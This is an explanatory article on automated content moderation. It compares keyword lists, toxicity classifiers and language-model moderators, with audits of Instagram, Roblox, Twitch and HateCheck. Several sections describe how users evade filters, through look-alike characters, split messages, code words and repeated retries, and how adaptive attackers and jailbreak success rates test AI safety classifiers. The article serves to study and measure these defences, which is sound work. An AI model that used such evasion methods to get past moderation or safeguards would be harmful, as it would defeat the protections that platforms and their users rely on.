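# Content moderation under deliberate evasion: keyword lists, toxicity classifiers and language-model moderators across languages

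## How do keyword lists, toxicity classifiers and language-model moderators judge a message?

Content moderation means reviewing what people write on an online service and acting on whatever breaks the service's rules, usually by blocking it, removing it or passing it to a human reviewer. On large services, software reviews messages first because there are too many for people to read. In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said the automation that platforms had adopted during the pandemic should be temporary. Two of its staff, York and McSherry (2026), treat it as permanent in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

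Most moderation software follows one of three designs. A keyword list is a fixed list of words or patterns, and the filter blocks or flags any message that contains one. A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score messages for abuse or some other harm. A language-model moderator is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that an operator asks to decide whether a message breaks a stated rule.

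Suppose a chat service forbids insulting other users, and these messages arrive:

- "You're an idiot."
- "He called me an idiot yesterday and nobody did anything about it."
- "I've had better advice from houseplants."

A human moderator would remove the open insult and the houseplant remark but leave the complaint. The houseplant remark is an example of what Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call implicit toxicity in *Guardians and Offenders*. Implicit toxicity is hostility expressed through devices such as sarcasm and metaphor, and it depends on knowledge the reader already has (here, that houseplants give no advice). Explicit toxicity, such as swearing, is visible in the words themselves.

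### Keyword lists

Discord is a chat platform whose communities set their own rules. Its developer documentation, *Auto Moderation*, describes a typical keyword list. An administrator enters words or phrases, and the filter looks for them in each message, ignoring upper and lower case. A wildcard symbol determines whether an entry must match a whole word, the start of a word or the end of one, or can match anywhere in the message. The filter can block a matching message before it goes out. Discord also supplies ready-made lists, including one for severe profanity, and lets a community exempt words it doesn't mind.

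With "idiot" on the list, the filter blocks the open insult and the complaint that reports it, because it compares strings of characters and both messages contain the word. The houseplant remark goes through. Exempting "idiot" would let both blocked messages through. Changing the matching options doesn't separate the insult from the complaint either, but it does affect which other messages are blocked. A whole-word entry for "idiot" misses "idiots". An entry that matches anywhere in a word catches the plural, but the same setting for "hell" also blocks "hello" and "shell".

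A keyword list is fast, cheap to run and predictable. Anyone who reads the list can tell why the filter stopped a message.

### Toxicity classifiers

To build a classifier, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method, people collect thousands of messages and label them safe or unsafe under a written policy. Training then adjusts the model until its output agrees with the labels. The classifier is not given the policy itself and learns the rule only from what the unsafe examples have in common, so a change of policy requires new training.

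Before a toxicity classifier or language model processes a message, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, word pieces or characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word such as "idiot" may be a single token, while "houseplants" may become "house" and "plants". Each token has a number, and the model works on these numbers, not on the letters. A small change of spelling that a reader barely notices can therefore give the model a quite different input.

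The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. It will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service scores each comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and separately for attributes such as insult and threat. The operator chooses the score above which to act.

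A classifier might give the open insult 0.95, the complaint 0.80 and the houseplant remark 0.15. (These scores are invented, but the pattern is realistic.) At a threshold of 0.7, the operator blocks the insult and the complaint, as the keyword list did. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lets the complaint through. But any threshold low enough to block the houseplant remark also blocks the complaint. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another, and it can't fix the classifier's mistake of scoring the complaint above the houseplant remark.

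Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service. They report that it labels counterspeech (replies that argue against hate) as hateful and systematically misses implicit hate speech, which would fit a reliance on slurs and other conspicuous words. They also explain that its scores are easy to misread because Jigsaw normalised them against a set in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real comment section. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that 80% of such messages are abusive. Perspective also scores each text in isolation, so "You're an idiot" gets the same score whether a stranger writes it in an argument or an old friend writes it as a joke.

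### Language-model moderators

A language-model moderator receives the rule along with the message. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of publicly downloadable models built for this purpose. Each model takes a policy and the content to check, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning.

For the chat service, the policy might read: "Remove messages that insult another user, with or without rude words. Keep messages that quote an insult in order to report it." A model that applies this policy correctly removes the open insult and the houseplant remark and keeps the complaint. A keyword list cannot express the second sentence of the policy, and a classifier would need many labelled complaints to approximate it. The operator of a language-model moderator can type it in and change it the next day, but must test whether a given model applies the policy correctly.

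A language-model moderator also needs more computing than a classifier. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard takes too much time and computing to run easily on everything on a platform, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it. In its own products, the company first runs small, fast classifiers tuned to miss little, then sends only the messages they flag to an internal reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its launches. This arrangement saves computing, but any message the small classifiers miss never reaches the larger model.

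### Where the filters sit

On a social platform or in a group chat, a filter checks the messages people send each other. It can run before a message appears, as Discord's does, or after it is posted. On a chatbot, it can check what the user types, what the model writes back, or both. A language model trained specifically to check chatbot conversations is called a guard model. Guard models and language-model moderators overlap. For example, the model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists both filtering a chatbot's input and output and labelling online content among the model's uses.

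According to Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for potential misuse. When they detect a request related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

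When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after a suspension, it added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes. Every filter operator has to choose between stricter and looser filtering, and discussing that choice properly requires a few metrics.

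### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of violating messages that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that violate the rule; Ofcom, the British communications regulator, defines it the same way. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here on a scale of 0 to 100, and it is low whenever either is low.

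Recall and the false positive rate each describe one group of messages. Precision mixes the groups, and so it depends on how common violations are. Take a service with 1,000,000 messages, of which 1% break the rules, and a filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
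| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches 9,000 violations and wrongly flags 19,800 acceptable messages. Precision is 9,000 out of 28,800, or about 31%, so more than two out of three flags are mistakes. In general, if b is the share of messages that violate the rule (the base rate), R the recall and F the false positive rate:

precision = (b × R) / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

To reach 90% precision in this example without losing recall, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

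Researchers often test on sets in which half the messages are abusive. On such a set, the same filter has a precision of about 98% and an F1 of 94, compared with an F1 of 46 on the service above. Because F1 depends on the base rate, there is good reason to distrust any F1 reported without one.

The 1% figure is also high for hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates from a 24-hour sample of Twitter that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged across languages, and 0.025% were violent hate speech. The example filter's precision falls to about 12% at 0.29%, and to about 1% at 0.025%. A rule against all insults would presumably apply to far more messages.

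Recall has a weakness too, because someone must first decide which messages are violations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess the safety of each of its own conversations just after responding. They report that it caught 78% of the conversations a stronger classifier had flagged, with a false positive rate of 1%. The labels came from that classifier rather than from people, so a harmful conversation it missed does not lower the 78%.

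### Ordinary messages, disguised messages and adaptive users

All these figures also depend on the writers' intent. Evasion means rewriting a message so that people still understand it but the filter lets it through. Studies often combine three conditions that need separate results.

In tests on ordinary messages, the senders are not trying to get past the filter. The false positive rate is most informative in these tests because they include the everyday traffic that a filter should leave alone.

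To test a filter on a fixed set of disguised messages, researchers rewrite violating messages in advance and run them through the filter once. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of disguised harmful messages that pass. If each message gets a single try, this rate is 100% minus recall on that set. Studies should also report the false positive rate, since a filter that blocked every message would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. The disguised message must also remain readable. A string that no reader can decode may pass the filter without insulting anyone, so a study that counts it as a success overstates the danger.

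An adaptive user sees what the filter blocked and rewrites the message until a version passes, so the chance of success depends on the number of tries. If each rewrite had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so a user who learns from each block should succeed more often, and one who keeps repeating the same failed idea will succeed less often.

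Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the measured success rate of attacks on chatbots can depend heavily on how successes are counted. An attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer. They took 160 prompts from an earlier study, which had reported a 31% success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, with one response per prompt. They drew 50 responses to each prompt, without disguising the prompts and at a setting that makes the output more random, and counted a success if any response was harmful. The rate was 83%. The two studies used different software to judge success, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that size comes mostly from the extra tries. Comparing attack success rates from different studies is therefore of little use unless the studies counted tries and successes in the same way.

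Testing under only one condition leaves a gap, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises developers to cover both intended use and deliberate attack. Anthropic's June 2026 tests of Fable 5 covered undisguised requests, a fixed set of disguises and an adaptive attacker, and the company's claims are more modest for each successive test. On hacking tasks with no attempt at evasion, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress. An outside partner tried single harmful requests with 30 publicly known disguises, and Fable 5 complied with none. In the third test, an automated attacker had 400 turns per task and could go back and start again whenever a filter blocked it. Anthropic claims only that Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than Anthropic's earlier generally available models did.

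## Why do keyword lists fail when users try to get around them?

Readers can recognise far more spellings of a word than anyone would think to put on a keyword list. Suppose a chat service bans an invented insult, "zinkle", and readers recognise four forms of each of its six letters: the letter itself, an accented version, a digit or symbol of similar shape, and a look-alike from another alphabet. Choosing one form for each letter gives 4⁶ = 4,096 spellings. A writer can also add or omit a dot in each of the five gaps between letters, which multiplies the total by 2⁵ = 32 and gives 131,072 spellings, only one of which is on the list.

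Some of these spellings are hard to read, especially those with every letter swapped and a dot in every gap. But a writer who changes at most two letters still has 154 spellings to choose from, or 4,928 if dots are allowed between letters. These counts leave out doubled letters, missing letters and spelling by sound.

An administrator can cover all 131,072 spellings with a single pattern that allows any of four forms of "z", an optional dot, any of four forms of "i", and so on. But the pattern covers only the forms its author thought of. If a user finds a fifth readable form of one letter, 32,768 new spellings get through, and the user needs only one of them. The administrator can close that gap with one edit, but somebody has to notice it first.

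So operators loosen the match, hoping that one entry will catch disguises nobody has listed. Each way of doing this also catches innocent words.

### Loosening the match

The usual first step is normalisation, which means converting text to a standard form before checking it. Software can put everything in lower case and strip the accents. It can also apply NFKC, one of several standard forms defined by Unicode, the international standard for encoding characters. NFKC turns variants such as extra-wide letters into ordinary ones. In English, these steps take little computation and do little harm.

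Removing punctuation turns "z.i.n.k.l.e" back into "zinkle", but it also turns "he'll" into "hell". If the software removes spaces as well, "the llama" contains "hell". Whole-word matching, which kept "hell" from matching inside "hello" and "shell", then stops working because there are no boundaries between words. Reducing repeated letters to one catches "ziiinkle", but the list entries need the same treatment, and "hell" becomes "hel", which matches "help" if entries can match anywhere in a word. A more careful rule joins letters only where each stands alone, but users can get past it by splitting the word into two halves.

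Normalisation also leaves look-alike letters untouched. The Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a" is a separate letter, not a variant, so NFKC doesn't convert it. For this problem the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) supplies a table of characters that people could confuse, and a method for comparing strings. Leaving aside text that runs from right to left, the method works as follows:

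1. Separate each accented letter into a letter and an accent.
2. Delete invisible characters.
3. Replace every remaining character with the standard look-alike given in the table.
4. Separate the accents again.

The result is a "skeleton", and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. "Zinkle" spelled with a lookalike Cyrillic letter has the same skeleton as the plain spelling.

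Some pairs of ordinary words also share a skeleton. The table replaces "m" with "rn" because the two look alike in many typefaces, so "bum" and "burn" have the same skeleton. A list that bans "bum" and compares skeletons will also block "burn". According to the standard, its test may be "overly inclusive". If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the method treats the first and third as alike, however different they look. The standard also describes a related test, which checks whether a string could pass for text in another alphabet and is expected to flag many legitimate strings in Latin and Cyrillic.

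These limits matter less when the table is used as intended, to check identifiers such as account names and web addresses. A service can refuse a suspicious account name and ask for another, but it can't reasonably do that with every sentence in a chat. Even deleting invisible characters, which is harmless in English, can turn one Persian word into another.

According to the blogger paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the table covers about 6,565 characters, and 31 of its entries conflict with normalisation. The old-fashioned long s (ſ), for instance, becomes "s" under NFKC but "f" under the table, so the outcome depends on which step the software runs first. Because the table is based on close visual resemblance, it omits most leet speak, in which digits and symbols replace letters they resemble only roughly. An operator has to add those substitutions by hand.

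A wildcard lets a keyword list catch substitutions that nobody predicted. An entry for "h", any character, then "ll" matches "hell" whatever character the user puts in place of the "e", but it also matches "hall", "hill" and "hull".

Software can match still more loosely by using edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. If it accepts anything within one edit of "zinkle", the entry matches 332 other strings of English letters, including "tinkle" and "winkle". Within two edits it also matches "single", "pickle" and "ankle". A disguise that changes three letters still gets past a two-edit limit, and a three-edit limit would also match "simple" and "uncle".

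How many false positives this produces depends on how common the innocent words are. Suppose that, in a million messages, 30 contain "zinkle" disguised by two edits and 300 contain "single". A filter that catches all 30 and flags every "single" has a precision of about 9%. Flagging "pickle" as well would lower it further.

### The Scunthorpe problem

In April 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. People call this kind of false match the Scunthorpe problem. Filters that look for strings inside longer words are prone to it, and other kinds of loose matching cause similar errors. In 2008 the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name because the filter compared words by sound, and "wh" in Māori is usually pronounced like an English "f".

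Whakatāne's remedy was to add its own name to a list of exceptions. This works, but only for one word at a time and usually after someone has complained. The administrator now has to maintain two lists, one of banned strings and one of harmless words that contain them, and the second keeps growing as place names, surnames and technical terms are added.

Filters can also burden people who have no say over them. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium changed the established name of a fictional god from the Cthulhu Mythos because it contains letters resembling a racial slur. Girdwood (2026) reported in *Why Chaosium changed Shub-Niggurath to Shub-Gorath for Old Ones Origins* that the company cited both algorithmic filters, which other companies run, and the comfort of people playing the game together.

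### Messages that no list can separate

Better matching helps only if the message contains a banned word, and the remark about advice from houseplants contains none. An administrator could add "houseplants" to the list, but that would also block harmless messages about houseplants.

Users can create the same difficulty deliberately with code words. Suppose a group agrees that "teapot" will stand for a banned insult. Once a moderator finds out, the administrator can list "teapot", but the list will then also catch innocent messages about tea, and the group can switch to "saucer". Listing a newly coined word with no innocent use doesn't affect other conversations, but the word still evades the list until someone outside the group understands it.

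Better string matching cannot catch evasion that depends on context, because a keyword list gives the same result whenever the characters are the same. If "nice teapot" is an insult in one conversation and a compliment in another, the list must be wrong about one of them. Telling them apart requires information from outside the message, such as who is speaking and what came before. Context is also needed to catch a banned word that a user splits between two messages, because a filter that checks each message separately finds only harmless fragments.

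### What Instagram users did

In 2012 Instagram began restricting searches for hashtags that promoted eating disorders. In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how people using those tags responded. Users had respelled the restricted tags, with an average of about 40 variants for each of the 17 tags that the researchers traced. The variants became more elaborate over time. Communities that used the variants showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for disordered eating than those that used the original tags.

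Forty is a small fraction of the possible spellings. People use hashtags to find each other's posts, and spreading a community over thousands of spellings would hide its posts from members as well as from the filter. This limit doesn't apply in a chat, where the reader is already present. But 40 spellings were enough, because Instagram had restricted particular tags and the near-copies remained searchable.

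The rise in participation is harder to interpret, because the people who adopted a new spelling may already have been the most committed. In that case, the restriction sorted users without making anyone more active. The content gives some reason for concern either way. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts under the variants mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. The university's headline also claims that banning words makes things worse, but a comparison of self-selected groups cannot support that.

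A follow-up study, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), examined more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community. It found that altered spellings grew more frequent over time and moved further from the original, as the three tags in the title illustrate. Newcomers adopted the most altered forms. If a filter uses edit distance, a limit that catches the early variants misses the later ones, and raising the limit catches more innocent words.

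The Georgia Tech team proposed leaving the tags searchable but changing what people found when they searched. A search could first show links to organisations that offer help, or the search box could suggest terms related to recovery. Neither measure gives users an obvious reason to invent a new spelling, but the team did not report testing either one.

### What Roblox users did

Roblox, a games platform popular with children, replaces blocked chat text with hash marks, so senders can quickly see which part of a message failed and immediately try again. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) studied how users did this.

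Roblox gives researchers no way to download chat, so Kaushik and Hasan's team recorded the chat window on public servers of four popular games in 2024 and 2025, then converted the video to text with character-recognition software. The software recovered about 92% of the messages in a sample that the team also transcribed by hand. The full collection has 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users, and about 4% of the messages contain masked text.

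To study evasion, the researchers selected users with at least seven masked messages, spread across the four games and across users whose messages Roblox had masked more or less often. They read each user's messages in order to see what followed a block, and continued until new users stopped yielding new kinds of evasion. By then they had covered 94 users and 12,612 messages. They describe six kinds of response, listed here with what each would mean for a plain keyword list:

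| Response to masking | Consequence for a keyword list |
|---|---|
| Splitting the text over several messages | No single message contains the listed word |
| Rewording or restating the message | The list works only if a listed word remains |
| Altering the spelling | The list needs looser matching |
| Using an abbreviation or code word | The list needs a new entry, which may block innocent uses |
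| Replacing letters with digits or symbols | The list needs a table of substitutions |
| Testing one version after another | Each result helps the user find what passes |

Splitting text across messages was the most frequent of the six evasion techniques in the reviewed messages. This fits a chat, where each message appears directly below the last and readers can easily join the pieces. Some users also commented on the filter while testing it, so they evidently knew it was there.

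The study shows how persistent users adapt, but not how common they are, because the researchers chose people whose messages Roblox had repeatedly masked. It does not give an attack success rate either. Blocked attempts appear in the recordings only as hash marks, so it is often impossible to tell what the user typed. Some apparent disguises may also be mistakes, because many of the players are children who misspell words by accident, and character-recognition software makes errors that can look like a disguise.

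The users in the study were also getting past a mixture of rules and trained models at the time of the recordings, rather than a keyword list alone. Kaushik and Hasan noticed that the hash marks sometimes covered a whole phrase, and concluded that the filter was not purely keyword-based. Roblox (2025) says that it built a rules-based text filter more than a decade ago and added a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies today's language models, about five years ago. A keyword list alone would have done no better against split messages and code words, and might have done better or worse against altered spellings, depending on how loosely it matched.

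Roblox has since changed the filter. *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (March 2026) describes a third component: very large models that make the decision when the specialised models are uncertain. The company reports better detection of leet speak and a twentyfold reduction in missed attempts to share or request personal information. It has also begun to rephrase profanity instead of masking it, and it notifies everyone in the chat when it does. The new filter does not work equally well in every language. *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) reports that it can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English.

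### What keyword lists do well

Roblox still keeps a rules-based component, partly because rules let it respond quickly to something new. According to Roblox, it can use them to block content within minutes of a real-world event. Because retraining a model takes longer, Roblox was exploring in 2025 whether AI could write rules automatically from user reports.

Keyword lists also need very little computing power. Roblox users sent an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day in early 2025, or about 70,000 a second, and the company's text models were handling more than 750,000 requests a second. To keep up, Roblox had to move its filter for personal information to specialised processors and shrink the underlying models. A keyword filter can check a message for thousands of entries in one pass on ordinary hardware, so a small forum can run one for almost nothing.

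Because a list is predictable, its mistakes are also easy to fix. A moderator can find the faulty entry and delete it, whereas retraining a model to correct a similar mistake may change other decisions too. For a school or local council that has to justify its decisions, a crude rule that everyone can inspect may be more useful than a model that scores somewhat better.

Exact matching is strongest where disguising the text would defeat the writer's purpose. For example, a link to a known scam site works only if every character is right. A user can break up the address and ask readers to put it back together, but fewer of them will bother. Scammers can also register new addresses, so the list has to be kept current. Exact matching is weakest against insults, which still offend when misspelled.

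Many people break rules without trying to evade the filter. They swear in anger, or don't know that the service forbids a word. Kaushik and Hasan found that Roblox usually masked common swear words, and that a small group of users accounted for most of the masked messages. When Roblox tested warnings and time-outs in text chat, filtered messages fell by 5%. That could also happen if users got better at evasion, but penalties arising from abuse reports fell by 6% in the same experiments, which suggests that at least some people behaved better.

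Kaushik and Hasan recommend more string matching for Roblox. They suggest that patterns and approximate matching, with regularly updated lists of slang and code words, might detect altered spellings better than language models do, in less time and with less computing. Roblox could then use language models for grooming and other harms that develop over a conversation. Kaushik and Hasan did not test this. A test would need to count false positives on ordinary chat as well as the disguised words caught, because approximate matching also blocks harmless words like "single" and "pickle".

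## Do trained toxicity classifiers read meaning or mostly words?

Toxicity classifiers respond mostly to words rather than meaning, judging by the English-language services that researchers have tested since 2020. A classifier scores the whole message instead of checking it against a list of banned words, so in principle it could tell an insult from a complaint about an insult. But its training rewards it for finding the words that abusive messages tend to contain. Some services do better than others, and the scores of the better ones carry more information about meaning than their yes-or-no decisions suggest.

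### How shortcuts arise

A typical classifier starts from a language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT has learned from a large body of text to predict missing words, so it represents words of similar meaning with similar internal numbers. Developers then train it on messages that people have labelled toxic (1) or acceptable (0). For each message, the model produces a score p between 0 and 1. The penalty is −log p for a toxic label and −log(1 − p) for an acceptable one. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, and each message influences the adjustment in proportion to the gap between its score and its label.

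Training reduces the gap between a classifier's score and the correct label, and a slur can close most of that gap quickly. If nearly every training message with a certain slur is labelled toxic, the model can learn to score such messages 0.99 from that word alone. The remaining gap is 0.01, so further training does almost nothing to make the model use the rest of the sentence. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that predicts the labels in its training data without capturing the rule behind them.

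Group names become shortcuts in the same way, although the words themselves are harmless. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined HateXplain, a set of human-written posts used to train and test classifiers. Annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing a neutral name for a minority group as hateful. If a model used only the group name to give these sentences a score p, its average penalty would be −0.85 log p − 0.15 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.85. "My neighbours are Muslim" would therefore start with a score of 0.85. Other words can lower the score only if the training data includes enough neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims.

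Narrow training data also gives classifiers accidental shortcuts. Hartmann's team notes that a single author wrote most of the racist tweets in one hate speech dataset, so a classifier could do well on it by recognising that person's habits.

Ordinary testing doesn't expose any of this. Developers usually test on labelled messages held back from training, but these contain the same slurs and group names as the training messages and come from the same authors. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) warned that a model can do deceptively well on such a test by learning simple rules.

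A classifier that depends on particular words is also vulnerable to changes in their spelling. BERT's tokenizer splits each word by taking the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then repeating this with the rest. "Pathetic" is common enough to stay whole. If a user drops the "i", the result is not in the vocabulary, and the tokenizer might split it into "path" and "etc". A reader sees a typing error, but the model receives the numbers that stand for "path" and "etc", which don't have much to do with abuse.

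Misspelling a toxic word rarely defeats a classifier completely. The rest of the sentence may contain other evidence of toxicity, and a model can learn a common misspelling if its training text includes enough examples.

### HateCheck and the early tests of Perspective

Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck to test whether classifiers rely on shortcuts. It has 3,728 short English test cases of 29 kinds. Each acceptable case closely resembles a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". A classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will label both sentences the same way and get one wrong.

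In results published in December 2020, Perspective API caught 98.6% of explicit statements of hatred, but it also flagged most sentences that only resembled one. It correctly classified just 3.8% of sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die, 15.6% of those that quote hate to condemn it, and 28.4% of those with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. It flagged 46% of positive statements like "I love immigrants". Two BERT classifiers trained on research datasets had the same weaknesses, and one of them flagged 78% of the positive statements.

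Altered spellings lowered recall. Perspective caught 68% to 89% of the hateful sentences and the BERT classifiers caught 38% to 70%, depending on the kind of change. A fourth system, SiftNinja, correctly classified 96% of the negated statements, but only because it flagged very little, including just 8% of the explicit hatred.

In another early test, which Hartmann and colleagues describe, Perspective recognised antisemitism only at a basic level.

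These results will soon apply to a discontinued tool, because Perspective API is about to close. It stopped taking new requests after February 2026. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to a replacement, and attributes the closure partly to lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four language models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their accuracy, averaged over hateful and acceptable cases, was 95% to 97%. Wang and Song single out MiniMax for its errors on sentences that quote hate to condemn it, but it still judged 84.4% of them correctly, whereas Perspective had managed 15.6%. Some bias remains, with Hy4 missing hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than identically worded hate against other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4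 points more often.

Some language models have done poorly on the same kind of quotation. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports average error rates of 77% to 94% for Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5.

High scores on HateCheck should also be discounted somewhat, because most of its sentences come from templates. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) compares it with a more varied set of sentences written by a language model. On three kinds of hateful sentence, the classifier HateBERT was up to 30 points more accurate on HateCheck than on the new set. HateCheck has also been public since 2020, so recent models may have been trained on its sentences.

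### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch is a live-streaming service where viewers chat beside the video. Its AutoMod tool uses machine learning to hold back unwanted messages. Each streamer chooses which kinds of content to filter and how strictly, with five settings from no filtering to maximum.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested Twitch's AutoMod between December 2024 and January 2025. They sent about 300,000 messages in channels that nobody outside the team could see. One automated account posted to the chat, a second recorded what appeared there, and a third recorded what AutoMod held back and why. Twitch repeatedly banned the accounts, probably as suspected fraud, so the team had to create 30.

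For the main test they sent more than 107,000 comments from four English datasets, with AutoMod's filters for hate at maximum:

| Dataset | Contents | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Sentences that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements about minority groups, with mostly implicit hate | 7% | 2% |
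| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real posts by hate groups and their followers on Twitter | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

The 22% is an average over this mixture, in which most of the hateful comments come from DynaHate and ToxiGen. A different mixture could have produced anything from 6% to 41%, and the 22% is not an estimate of how much of the hate on Twitch gets past moderation.

DynaHate has the highest recall in the table, but it is AutoMod's worst result because AutoMod flagged 41% of both the hateful and the acceptable sentences. A flag therefore didn't help distinguish hateful sentences from acceptable ones. Nearly three quarters of the acceptable sentences AutoMod flagged contained profanity. Across three of the datasets, about 90% of the hateful comments it missed contained no profanity.

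A streamer could not solve the problem with a stricter setting either. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, recall rose from 5.3% at the lowest active setting to 6.4% at the maximum.

Three smaller experiments give more direct evidence of what AutoMod responds to. In one, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had missed. When they replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for the same group, AutoMod caught all 110. AutoMod was right to stop the altered posts, since Twitch bans hateful slurs, but the originals were already hostile to the same people.

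In another experiment, AutoMod flagged most harmless sentences that contained sensitive phrases. The researchers chose 20 phrases, none of them slurs, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to use them in educational or empowering ways. One sentence said that LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at its medium setting and 98.5% at maximum, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear. Because the researchers picked the phrases for their sensitivity, these figures are a poor guide to ordinary chat.

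The last of the three experiments changed spellings. AutoMod caught all 50 sensitive phrases in their normal form. When GPT-4o respelled them by sound, recall fell to 42%. Adding spaces or punctuation reduced it to about 20%, and masking some letters reduced it to 4%, or two phrases. GPT-4o also wrote a new sentence for each version, but the new sentences alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall. AutoMod still caught some of the most notorious slurs after every change except reversing the letters, which many readers would also miss. Twitch may have listed variants of these slurs by hand, or the training data may have contained many of them.

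Part of the system seems to be a keyword list. Some messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue, and most of these contained particular slurs. Shukla and colleagues suspect that a platform-wide filter removes them before AutoMod runs. In a test with AutoMod's filter for race and religion switched off, these removals accounted for 37.4% of the recall on hate against Black people, but only 6.1% for Jewish people and 8.6% for Muslims.

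The researchers also tested whether AutoMod uses context from earlier messages. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful posts whether they arrived alone or mixed with 100 harmless ones. This is weak evidence that AutoMod ignores context, because unrelated messages shouldn't change the decision of a filter that does use it.

To see whether other software could do better, the team gave Twitch's rules on hateful conduct to seven language models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Ministral and DeepSeek-R1 families and had them label 10,000 of the comments, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful comments, while AutoMod caught 24%. Their F1 scores ranged from 69 to 79, compared with 34 for AutoMod.

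Because half the comments in the set are hateful, the false positive rate can be calculated from recall and F1. This gives rates of roughly 20% to 37% for the language models and about 17% for AutoMod. Some of the models' extra recall therefore came from flagging more comments of both kinds. But two of the seven models had three times AutoMod's recall with a false positive rate near 20%, so they were also much better at telling hateful comments from acceptable ones. The comparison leaves out speed and cost, which matter in a live chat. It also may not reflect current products, since all seven models are now old and Twitch may have changed AutoMod.

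The audit is also limited to one platform and English text, and it doesn't include realistic conversations. Shukla and colleagues left out AutoMod's separate filters for hostility, profanity and sexual content, which might have caught some of the missed messages. They also left out Smart Detection, an option that learns from the decisions of a channel's own moderators.

The team kept machine-written ToxiGen sentences as hateful only if another trained classifier, based on a relative of BERT called RoBERTa, had scored them 0.8 or higher. AutoMod missed 93% of these sentences, so a trained classifier can flag hateful sentences that AutoMod misses. This doesn't show that the other classifier is a good one, because the selection removed every hateful sentence it had missed.

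### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues tested five content moderation services that companies offer to other websites. They sent more than five million queries, all in English, between March and August 2024. OpenAI's model dated from August 2023 and Google's from March 2023. The other providers did not disclose a date.

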